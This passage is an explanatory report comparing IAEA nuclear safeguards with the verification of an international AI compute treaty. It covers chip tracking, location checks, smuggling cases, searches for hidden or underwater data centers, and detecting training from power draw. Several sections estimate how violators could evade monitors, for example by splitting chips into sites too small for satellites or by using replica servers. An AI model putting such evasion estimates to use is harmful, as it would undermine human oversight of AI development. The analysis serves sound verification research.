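The standard safeguards agreement gives the IAEA the goal of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but does not define "timely" or "significant". After several years of work, an advisory group of technical experts proposed figures in 1977 for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, stresses that the group offered these figures as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and that the IAEA accepted them as guidelines, not requirements.

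A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, after allowing for losses during manufacture. The group tied the detection time to the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if its workshops were ready and it had already built and tested the rest of the bomb. The table combines the current quantities and conversion times with the timeliness goals that Cochran quotes from the glossary's earlier edition.

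| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or uranium containing 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel or chemical compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | Uranium containing 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

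U-235 is the kind of uranium atom that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises its share from under 1 percent in natural uranium to a few percent in most reactor fuel and about 90 percent in weapons. The IAEA classifies uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent U-235 or more.

Cochran, who wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, found both the quantities and the times inadequate. The group estimated that a technically advanced state could build a one-kiloton bomb with 1 kg of plutonium, and that an unskilled state would need only 6 kg for a 20-kiloton bomb. It wanted the IAEA to reduce the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight.

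He accepts the conversion time of 7 to 10 days for metal because, by his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But a state that met this schedule could finish its bomb parts well before a one-month deadline for detecting the diversion. Inspections are even less frequent than the goals imply, because the IAEA lacks money and member states resist.

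Cochran also argues that detection within days would leave too little time for diplomacy, or even for the IAEA's staff to report to its board and the board to the Security Council. The conversion times assume a state that has prepared everything else in advance, and many states would be slower. But more frequent inspections would not solve the problem if a state had prepared. Other governments would have more time only if the state held no material that it could convert to weapons use so quickly.

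### A plant that handles eight tonnes

The limits of accounting are clearest at large reprocessing plants. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1 percent, its annual balance has an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity.

To keep false alarms to 1 percent, inspectors would have to ignore any material unaccounted for (MUF) below about 186 kg, or 2.33 standard deviations. If the operator diverted 8 kg, or one significant quantity, the chance of an alarm would be about 1.3 percent, compared with 1 percent in a year with no diversion. The operator would have to take about 290 kg, or 36 significant quantities, before the chance of an alarm reached 90 percent. Cochran similarly estimates that a state with a large declared plant could divert a significant quantity in about a month without detection, unless someone informed on it.

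One remedy is to balance the material accounts more often, such as weekly. The plant handles about 154 kg in a week, so a 1 percent error is only 1.5 kg, and a sudden loss of 8 kg would almost certainly trigger the alarm. But with 52 tests a year, each with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a plant with no diversion has a 41 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

Weekly balances help much less when someone diverts plutonium slowly. Someone who took 8 kg over a year would remove about 154 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error. Inspectors can add up the weekly results, and if the errors are purely random, the uncertainty for the year falls from 80 kg to about 11 kg, which still gives only about a 5 percent chance of noticing the loss. If the errors come from one badly calibrated instrument, the uncertainty stays at 80 kg. These figures are also optimistic, because the plutonium inside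 tanks and pipes has to be measured at the start and end of every week, which adds error.

### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

Accounting alone cannot protect such a plant, so the IAEA also monitors the routes material could take out. After inspectors measure a container's contents, they can close it with a seal that shows tampering. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they do not need to measure the contents again. The simplest seals are wire or fiber loops with unique markings. Electronic seals check the loop continuously and log each opening. The IAEA says it has "continuity of knowledge" when it can use seals, cameras and other instruments to account for an item for the whole time between visits.

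Other instruments measure the material itself. Radiation detectors count used fuel bundles as they leave certain reactors, or register fuel passing through a gateway. Sensors on a research reactor's cooling system show how much power it has produced, which indicates whether it might have made undeclared plutonium. Where the government agrees, instruments send the IAEA encrypted data and reports on their own condition, so staff learn quickly of a fault or tampering.

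At the eight-tonne plant, a diverter would have to get the plutonium past these devices as well as hide the loss in the accounts. But a broken seal or a blank camera does not prove that anyone took anything. Inspectors check by measuring the material again, and at a plant full of liquids and powders, the new measurement is subject to the same large error.

Large plants also need many inspectors. The standard agreement limits routine inspection of a plutonium plant to 30 × √L person-days a year, where L is in effect the larger of the plant's stock and its annual throughput, in kilograms. For 8 tonnes, the limit is about 2,700 person-days, or about seven inspectors on site every day.

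Inspectors can be effective with fewer visits if the operator cannot predict them. At some fuel factories, the operator submits records to an electronic mailbox almost as the work happens, and inspectors arrive on random dates at short notice. The operator therefore has to submit the records before knowing whether anyone will check them. The same method could work for a data center's job logs. Inspectors may also visit several sites at once so that a government cannot move material between sites to have it counted twice.

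### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, declared its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and let inspectors check the fuel about twice a year. The inspectors always found the fuel in place. During the 1980s, Iraq also ran a large secret program to enrich uranium with electromagnets, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha and partly at undeclared sites. The program came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

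The inspectors had missed Iraq's program partly because their rights were limited. On routine inspections they could visit only agreed "strategic points" and see the related records. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had to consult the government and needed a reason for suspicion. Its accounts of the declared fuel were correct, but they did not include uranium that Iraq had never declared.

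After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel for a bomb. An inspection that November found nothing missing. Allied bombing in January 1991 stopped the work before Iraq had recovered any uranium. With inspections six months apart, Iraq might have finished the extraction before the next one.

The IAEA responded in 1993 with a program to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues (2019), in *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation*, trace the background to the reforms through South Africa and North Korea as well as Iraq. The program led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement. It requires governments to report uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, certain research that uses no nuclear material, and every building on a nuclear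 site. Inspectors may visit and take samples at many more places, often with 24 hours' notice. If they find no sign of diversion or hidden work in a country with the protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first reached that conclusion in 1999.

Even with the protocol, inspectors may not know where to look. Cochran quotes an estimate by the safeguards specialist Marvin Miller that a hidden centrifuge plant could make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year while occupying about 500 square meters and using less than 100 kilowatts of power. A thousand H100s, with their servers and cooling, would use more than ten times as much power.

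### North Korea

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste and wiped surfaces in the laboratory to collect traces of material. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the amount of americium in a sample shows when someone last purified it. The results pointed to several operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that was supposed to have come from it.

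The evidence showed that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing amount was a few grams or enough for a bomb. To find out, the IAEA asked in February 1993 for a special inspection of two sites where American satellite photographs suggested hidden waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on the country to comply but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about the fuel's history.

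A deal with the United States that October froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring, and the freeze lasted eight years. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors had discovered the false declaration within months, fourteen years before the test. They had named the places they needed to see, but no government or international body made North Korea open them.

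### Iran

For a time, monitoring in Iran was much more extensive than ordinary safeguards. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment, applied the Additional Protocol and let the IAEA monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the protocol and the extra monitoring together cost €10.4 million a year. President Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018. Iran began abandoning its commitments a year later, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the agreement and the protocol.

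In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. The IAEA reports that it permanently lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges. Ordinary inspections continued, and shortly before June 2025 the IAEA confirmed that all Iran's enrichment activities remained under safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. But inspectors no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made, so they could not rule out that some were in a plant they had never seen.

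On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged a visit for June 13. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on June 22. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency signed a plan for new inspections in September in Cairo, but Iran terminated it in November. Israel and the United States attacked again on February 28, 2026.

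The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 4, 2026) reports that, of the 22 nuclear facilities Iran had declared, inspectors had visited only those at the Bushehr power station since the latest attacks. By the agency's last estimate, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on the day the bombing began in 2025. That contains about 265 kg of U-235, more than ten significant quantities, and Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* also puts it at enough for ten weapons after further enrichment. The agency could not say where the uranium was. Satellite pictures showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of it, but not what the vehicles carried.

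Access had not improved by November 2026. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported from a November 19 board meeting that the only inspections in the previous quarter had again been at Bushehr. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. By then the agency had not checked the highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although its timeliness goal was one month.

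Western governments accused Iran of stonewalling and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran said talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, but that it would resume full safeguards when conditions allowed. Iran's obstruction began well before the bombing, so the attacks do not explain all of it. But the attacks showed that declaring a site to inspectors does not protect it. That could make other governments less willing to list their most valuable data centers, particularly under a scheme like Plan A, in which each side deliberately leaves its chips open to destruction.

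### Hiding the centrifuges from the inspectors

Iran's case concerns whether inspectors can enter at all. Countries that do admit inspectors often dispute what they may see, especially at enrichment plants. A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and its design is a commercial secret that would also help anyone trying to build a nuclear weapon.

In the early 1980s Germany, Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia worked out a compromise for inspecting centrifuge plants. Inspectors do most of their checks outside the centrifuge halls, but may enter at short notice to look around, measure radiation, take samples and apply seals, under rules that protect the centrifuge design. These visits are meant to deter an operator from making weapons-grade uranium between scheduled inspections.

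Brazil put up panels that hid the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, which it was preparing to open in 2004. It said it had to protect its own technology, but the IAEA objected that inspectors could not do their job. By November they had agreed that inspectors would see the pipes and valves leading to and from the centrifuges, but not the machines themselves. Inspectors could still measure the uranium going in and coming out, and check that no extra pipe led it elsewhere. The Additional Protocol, which Brazil has never accepted, calls such arrangements managed access and allows them only if inspectors can still do the checks they need.

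Inspectors don't need to see the centrifuges, partly because enriched uranium escapes as tiny particles that settle on nearby surfaces. They can wipe a surface and analyze the particles to tell whether a plant has made weapons-grade uranium. Miller, quoted by Cochran, says this method has dramatically improved confidence in detecting such production since 1995. He also says that inspectors could not, as of 2005, verify a plant's enrichment capacity, so an operator could understate it and secretly make extra low-enriched uranium. A hidden plant starting with that uranium would have much less work left to do.

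### Chips compared with uranium

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. They are solid objects that can carry serial numbers, so the right comparison is with a reactor's fuel assemblies, where the MUF should be zero, not with the eight-tonne plant. Measurement error could not explain a missing chip. Seals and cameras could also show whether anyone had taken chips out of a monitored building. The Scher treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites serves much the same purpose as the significant quantity.

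Counting chips does not show what they are doing. The closest nuclear parallel is the centrifuge, because the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Miller estimates that once an operator had rearranged a centrifuge plant to make weapons-grade uranium, the plant would need only hours to reach full production. Chips that serve a chatbot can switch to training about as fast, because the operator only has to load different software. If monitors set their timeliness goals by conversion time, as the 1977 group did, they would have to watch the chips almost continuously.

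Uranium and plutonium also carry physical traces of what people have done with them, which is how inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration. A chip used for a forbidden training run, by contrast, is physically much the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Unless a device recorded the work at the time, an inspector who arrived later would find all the chips in place and learn nothing about the run. Measurements of computing work, unlike counts of chips, also have a margin of error, as measurements of nuclear material do at a reprocessing plant. If that error were 10%, the operator of the 10,000-chip site described earlier could hide a forbidden run within it.

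Even simple chip accounts need a correct opening stock, the B in the MUF equation. North Korea's accounts began with a false declaration, and in Iran the IAEA can no longer reconstruct the stock of centrifuges. Buyers have already received millions of AI chips that they never had to report to an international inspector, so monitors would first have to find out how many there are and who has them.

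## Counting AI chips and finding hidden data centers

Monitors would have to find the AI chips that companies already own and record each new one as it left the factory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), by two researchers at the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, divides the control of compute into three problems: keeping the owners of monitored chips from breaking the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight published proposals under these headings and found that the proposals focus more on monitored chips than on new or hidden ones.

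### Why new chips are easy to count

Very few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic, the part of a chip that does the arithmetic. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the logic with data. A packaging plant then joins the logic and memory. TSMC dominates that step too, and no rival matches its scale or yield.

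Inspectors at AI chip plants could record each chip before it left. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a scheme in which monitors follow every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Governments would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else, and would stop production at any factory that monitors could not watch. If the tracking failed, governments could halt all production of new AI chips, which would be feasible because only a handful of plants make them.

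A secret factory is not a realistic way around this at present, because a plant that can make frontier chips is too large and complex to hide. Simpler chips would be easier to make in secret, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the factory would still be easier to find than the data center it supplied.

The analysis covers specialized AI chips and leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors. It also sets aside legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. China makes some of its own AI chips, so it would have to let foreign inspectors into its AI chip factories as well.

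### Following a chip after its sale

Chips become harder to track once they leave the factory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how some customers buy directly from Nvidia and others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro. Others go through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Under US law, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know it intends to divert them, although they may not ignore warning signs.

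The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls, keeps shipment records that show how many chips a buyer has received over time, but not how many are in its building today. The bureau requires only one class of approved foreign data centers to keep a running inventory and report twice a year. A chip register used to enforce a pause would need such an inventory from every owner.

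Monitors can also check the location of a chip that is running. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a built-in secret key, which proves which chip answered. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so the time t between message and reply, in milliseconds, sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ 100 km × t

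A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 1,000 kilometers away. If a reseller had moved a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, a server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25 milliseconds for the reply. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. The check depends on the key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracted the key could send replies from somewhere else.

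Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the method as highly feasible but relatively imprecise, and think it would take two to four years to set up. Avellar and Grunewald think it would take about one year. Even an imprecise check could show that a chip is no longer in Malaysia. Enforcing the Scher treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites is harder, because it requires knowing which building a chip is in. The check also fails for chips in transit or in a warehouse, since a chip without power cannot reply.

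Avellar and Grunewald would therefore combine several methods. Electronic checks would run continuously, and an anomaly would lead to a video inspection or a visit. Visits are more reliable than videos, which an operator could stage or generate with AI, but they take more labor. Another option is to ask an owner to send back a particular chip at short notice.

### The US bill on chip location

Congress was close to requiring some form of location checking in December 2026. The first version of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips it covered. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the department a year.

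The later version also lets the department choose among several methods, so on-site audits could replace electronic checks. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a reader with no legal background, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced. An owner who knew the date could move chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits to fuel factories for the same reason.

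Industry and its critics disagree about whether the electronic checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this.

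The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that location checks would be unreliable at scale and could create new security holes. It compares them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption device that had a deliberate back door and in which a researcher found a major flaw. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that would limit where a chip can run.

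In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) listed the bill with two other export-control bills that senators planned to attach to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet released the final text of this one.

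The committee's version applies only to chips that are sent to foreign countries or change hands there. It would give the US government more information about American chips abroad, but it would give China none about chips in the United States.

### What smuggling cases show

At a Senate hearing on the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). On an earlier trip to Taiwan, he had said there was no evidence of any diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* disputed that claim, pointing out that vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold H100s.

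Prosecutors and journalists have described smuggling on very different scales. The National (2025) reported on an indictment over about 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2025) cited an estimate that $1 billion worth of controlled chips had reached China in three months. At about $31,000 each, the price implied by the Scher treaty proposal, that would buy some 32,000 H100s. Smuggled chips may cost more, so the number could be lower.

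A 2026 indictment shows how a smuggler might deceive inspectors. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary, three men affiliated with Super Micro allegedly conspired to send servers to China and replace them with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Reading serial numbers would not have exposed the replicas, so Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to test that the equipment works and check the labels for tampering.

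Nvidia employees visited the Malaysian data centers of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's chips. They reported no evidence to support claims that chips had been diverted, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang testified, according to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026). But they got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them to look at some boxes of chips awaiting installation, and Nvidia's general counsel stopped further sales. Chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months, according to the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is investigating.

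Electronic location checks could not have settled the question, because chips still in their boxes can't respond to them. According to Cotton's letter, Megaspeed accounted for nearly 2 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data center sales in one year. Plan A would allow at most 1.5 percent of the world's chips outside its licensed sites, so uncertainty about a few customers of that size could use up the whole allowance.

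These cases occurred under US export controls, which China has no obligation to help enforce. A treaty would oblige China to declare its imports, which would probably reduce ordinary smuggling. It would do less to stop a government that wanted the chips for its own secret project.

### Counting the chips that already exist

Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, has tried to work out who owns the world's AI chips. The total was 20.2 million in the Epoch AI figures that Koopmanschap and Barten used in their July 2026 paper. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

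Koopmanschap and Barten count "frontier AI chips", but they compare the missing ones with data centers measured in H100-equivalents. The two units differ because one recent chip can do the work of two or more H100s. The calculations here treat the total as H100-equivalents. Chipmakers have kept selling since those figures came out, so the total in December 2026 must be higher.

Epoch AI knows much less about where the chips are. Using permits, company documents and satellite pictures, it identified data centers that house about 3 million of them, or 15 percent. Most of the 15.7 million chips with a known owner therefore had no confirmed location in its census. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, and governments could use their legal powers and intelligence agencies to find more.

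Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden data center. The limit holds only if known owners declare all their chips. A government could also hide chips that belong to a well-known company, and monitors who knew the company's name still wouldn't know which building to search.

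### What satellites, power records and informants can find

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a data center needs equipment to remove it. This equipment makes a large data center recognizable from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts but could fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. At that power it would normally have cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers stands out.

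The equipment in smaller data centers is more ordinary. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each site would need to complete a forbidden training run. The times are based on 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100-equivalent, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed. This is a more cautious estimate than the round figure of 10^15 used earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
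|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling plant on a very large scale | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Common air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container | 10 months | 79 years |

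The 10-megawatt detection limit for satellites rests on one test of Joshua Clymer's data center classifier. The classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to set the limit precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads even with only one false alarm per thousand buildings.

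Electricity records provide separate evidence because a data center's power use stays nearly flat, while most commercial buildings use more by day than at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. One study estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Power records can shorten the list of buildings to inspect, but monitors need the utility's cooperation to get them, and a site with its own generator may not appear in them.

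Informants can find things that satellites and utilities can't, because employees know what a building is for. Sales records and building permits may connect the building to a chip buyer. Monitors could also notice when AI researchers leave their usual jobs. All these sources become less useful as sites shrink, because a small site needs fewer workers, permits and purchases.

Intercepting communications is of limited help because most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building. Sensors that detect vibration or sound have to be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspected data center, even an underground one, but cannot be used to search a whole country.

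### Why the search for hidden sites fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten consider how each of their three problems changes as a violation requires less compute. Monitors would check each chip at a known site individually, so the same checks would work for 100 chips or 100,000. Monitoring would cost more as more owners became capable of a violation, but monitors could cut the power as a last resort. New chips would come from the same few factories regardless of the compute limit.

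Lowering the limit makes hidden sites harder to find, because each one is harder to recognize and more buildings could contain one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searches can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that the chances of finding smaller sites drop sharply. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

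This argument is about how the difficulty changes with size. It does not show that the other two problems are easier today, since Koopmanschap and Barten assume that a scheme with inspectors, tracking and a power switch would solve them. The smuggling cases show that exporters and governments do not yet track every new chip. If they did, monitors would need to find the undeclared chips only once, when the treaty began. Without that tracking, the hidden stock could keep growing, and monitors would have to keep searching for hidden sites.

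How small a site monitors must be able to find depends on the treaty's limit on training compute. Four of the eight proposals specify a limit: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, which would give monitors a long time to find it. A site with 1,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month.

### Data centers under the sea

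*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could train a frontier model underwater with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and whether anyone would notice. Underwater data centers already exist on a small scale. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 percent failed. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial capsules off Hainan.

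A seabed data center of this size would need 150 to 200 megawatts, well within the capacity of existing undersea cables, and seawater would carry away the heat. The main obstacle is repair. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Nobody could clean a fiber connector or replace a failed link inside a sealed capsule, as technicians do on land, so the operator would need a great deal of spare equipment and would still lose time.

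Once the underwater data center was running, monitors would probably not find it from above. Satellite cameras and radar cannot see a capsule at the depths companies use now, and the warming at the surface would usually be lost in natural variation. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away, but ships and wind farms make similar sounds. The microphones would probably have to be inside the suspected country's territorial waters, so a treaty would have to allow them there.

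Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site would need. Satellites can track these ships and monitor the few shipyards able to build large pressure vessels. Repeated maintenance visits would give more chances to detect the site, although a cable laid before monitoring began might go unnoticed.

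Teague and colleagues conclude that a violator would more likely choose an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building than an underwater site, where repairs are harder. Their estimates are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but the conclusion does not depend on precise figures. A much smaller underwater site would need fewer repairs, but sites of that size are already hard to recognize on land.

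### If 1.5 percent of the chips went missing

Plan A's target of 98.5 percent coverage could leave about 303,000 of 20.2 million H100-equivalents untracked. If these were gathered in one place and each ran at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, together they would perform 1.2 × 10^20. At that rate, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about nine and a half days, and the Scher treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two hours.

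Gathering 303,000 chips in secret would be hard. At one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, the figure behind the 10-megawatt limit, the site would draw about 300 megawatts. Adding the underwater study's allowance for servers and networking would raise this to about 450 megawatts. Both are at least thirty times the size at which satellites can reliably detect a data center. In one design that Teague and colleagues cite, 8,192 chips need 292 network switches, so 303,000 would need more than 10,000. At the Llama 3 failure rate, failures would interrupt training about every ten minutes, and the site would need a large permanent repair crew. Many suppliers, builders and technicians would therefore know enough to expose the site.

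The same percentage will represent more computing power as the world's stock of chips grows. Plan A's estimate of the chips China could secretly acquire before a deal implies that the world will have more than 100 million H100-equivalents by then. The median estimate for China's secret chips is 1.5 million, five times the number in this example. At the same speed, those chips would reach 10^26 FLOP in under two days. The estimate is a forecast of what American intelligence would miss, and nobody has yet tested it against a real search.

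The owner could also divide the 303,000 chips among about 300 sites of 1,000, each too small for satellites to recognize reliably. Any one of these sites could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP on its own in 29 days, while drawing about a megawatt and using cooling equipment like a supermarket's. Training one model across all the sites would be slower and harder than training it in one building, because the sites would have to exchange data over long distances.

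## Experiments in detecting AI training from power use

Once monitors have located a data center, they still need to know whether its operator is secretly training a model there. Between June and November 2026, researchers published four experiments on whether monitors could detect this training from the chips' power use.

### Why training has a regular beat

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model. Each chip draws a lot of power while it processes its share of the data, then less while the chips exchange their corrections to the model's weights. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) relies on published measurements in which processing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle and power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange. Because the chips keep in step, their swings add up,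 and the whole building's power use rises and falls with them.

Power use during inference fluctuates a great deal, but usually not at a steady frequency. Users send questions of different lengths at random times, and the software adds and removes requests at every step, so the length of a step keeps changing. Processing a question also takes more power than generating the answer, which adds short bursts at irregular intervals. One exception is a data center that works through a large batch of documents overnight, repeating the same operation on each group.

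Monitors have to look for a pattern over time because a single reading can't reliably distinguish training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) compared 286 non-training setups with training by how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it fetches from memory. About 35 percent of the non-training setups fell within the range for training.

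A chip working alone doesn't wait for other chips, so the regular rise and fall in its power draw is much smaller. On one A100, the change was only about 0.4 percent. But a sensor close to the chip can pick up finer detail, including the moment when the software updates the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current.

### Recognizing training on a single chip

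For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200, a newer data center chip than the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, taking ten million readings a second. The chip was training a model in 510 recordings, running inference in 170, and idle or doing other work, such as sorting numbers, in 250. The training and inference recordings covered 17 openly available models with 4 to 21 billion weights.

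Gargiulo and Kulp then fitted a classifier in which hundreds of decision trees vote, first on whether the chip is doing AI work and then on whether that work is training. It labeled 97 percent of recordings correctly, including those of models it had not been fitted to. Labeling every recording "training" would have been right 55 percent of the time. Accuracy was still about 95 percent when they kept only one reading in 256, so the sensor did not need to be so fast. However, their inference recordings covered only the processing of prompts, not the writing of answers, which takes up much of a chatbot's time.

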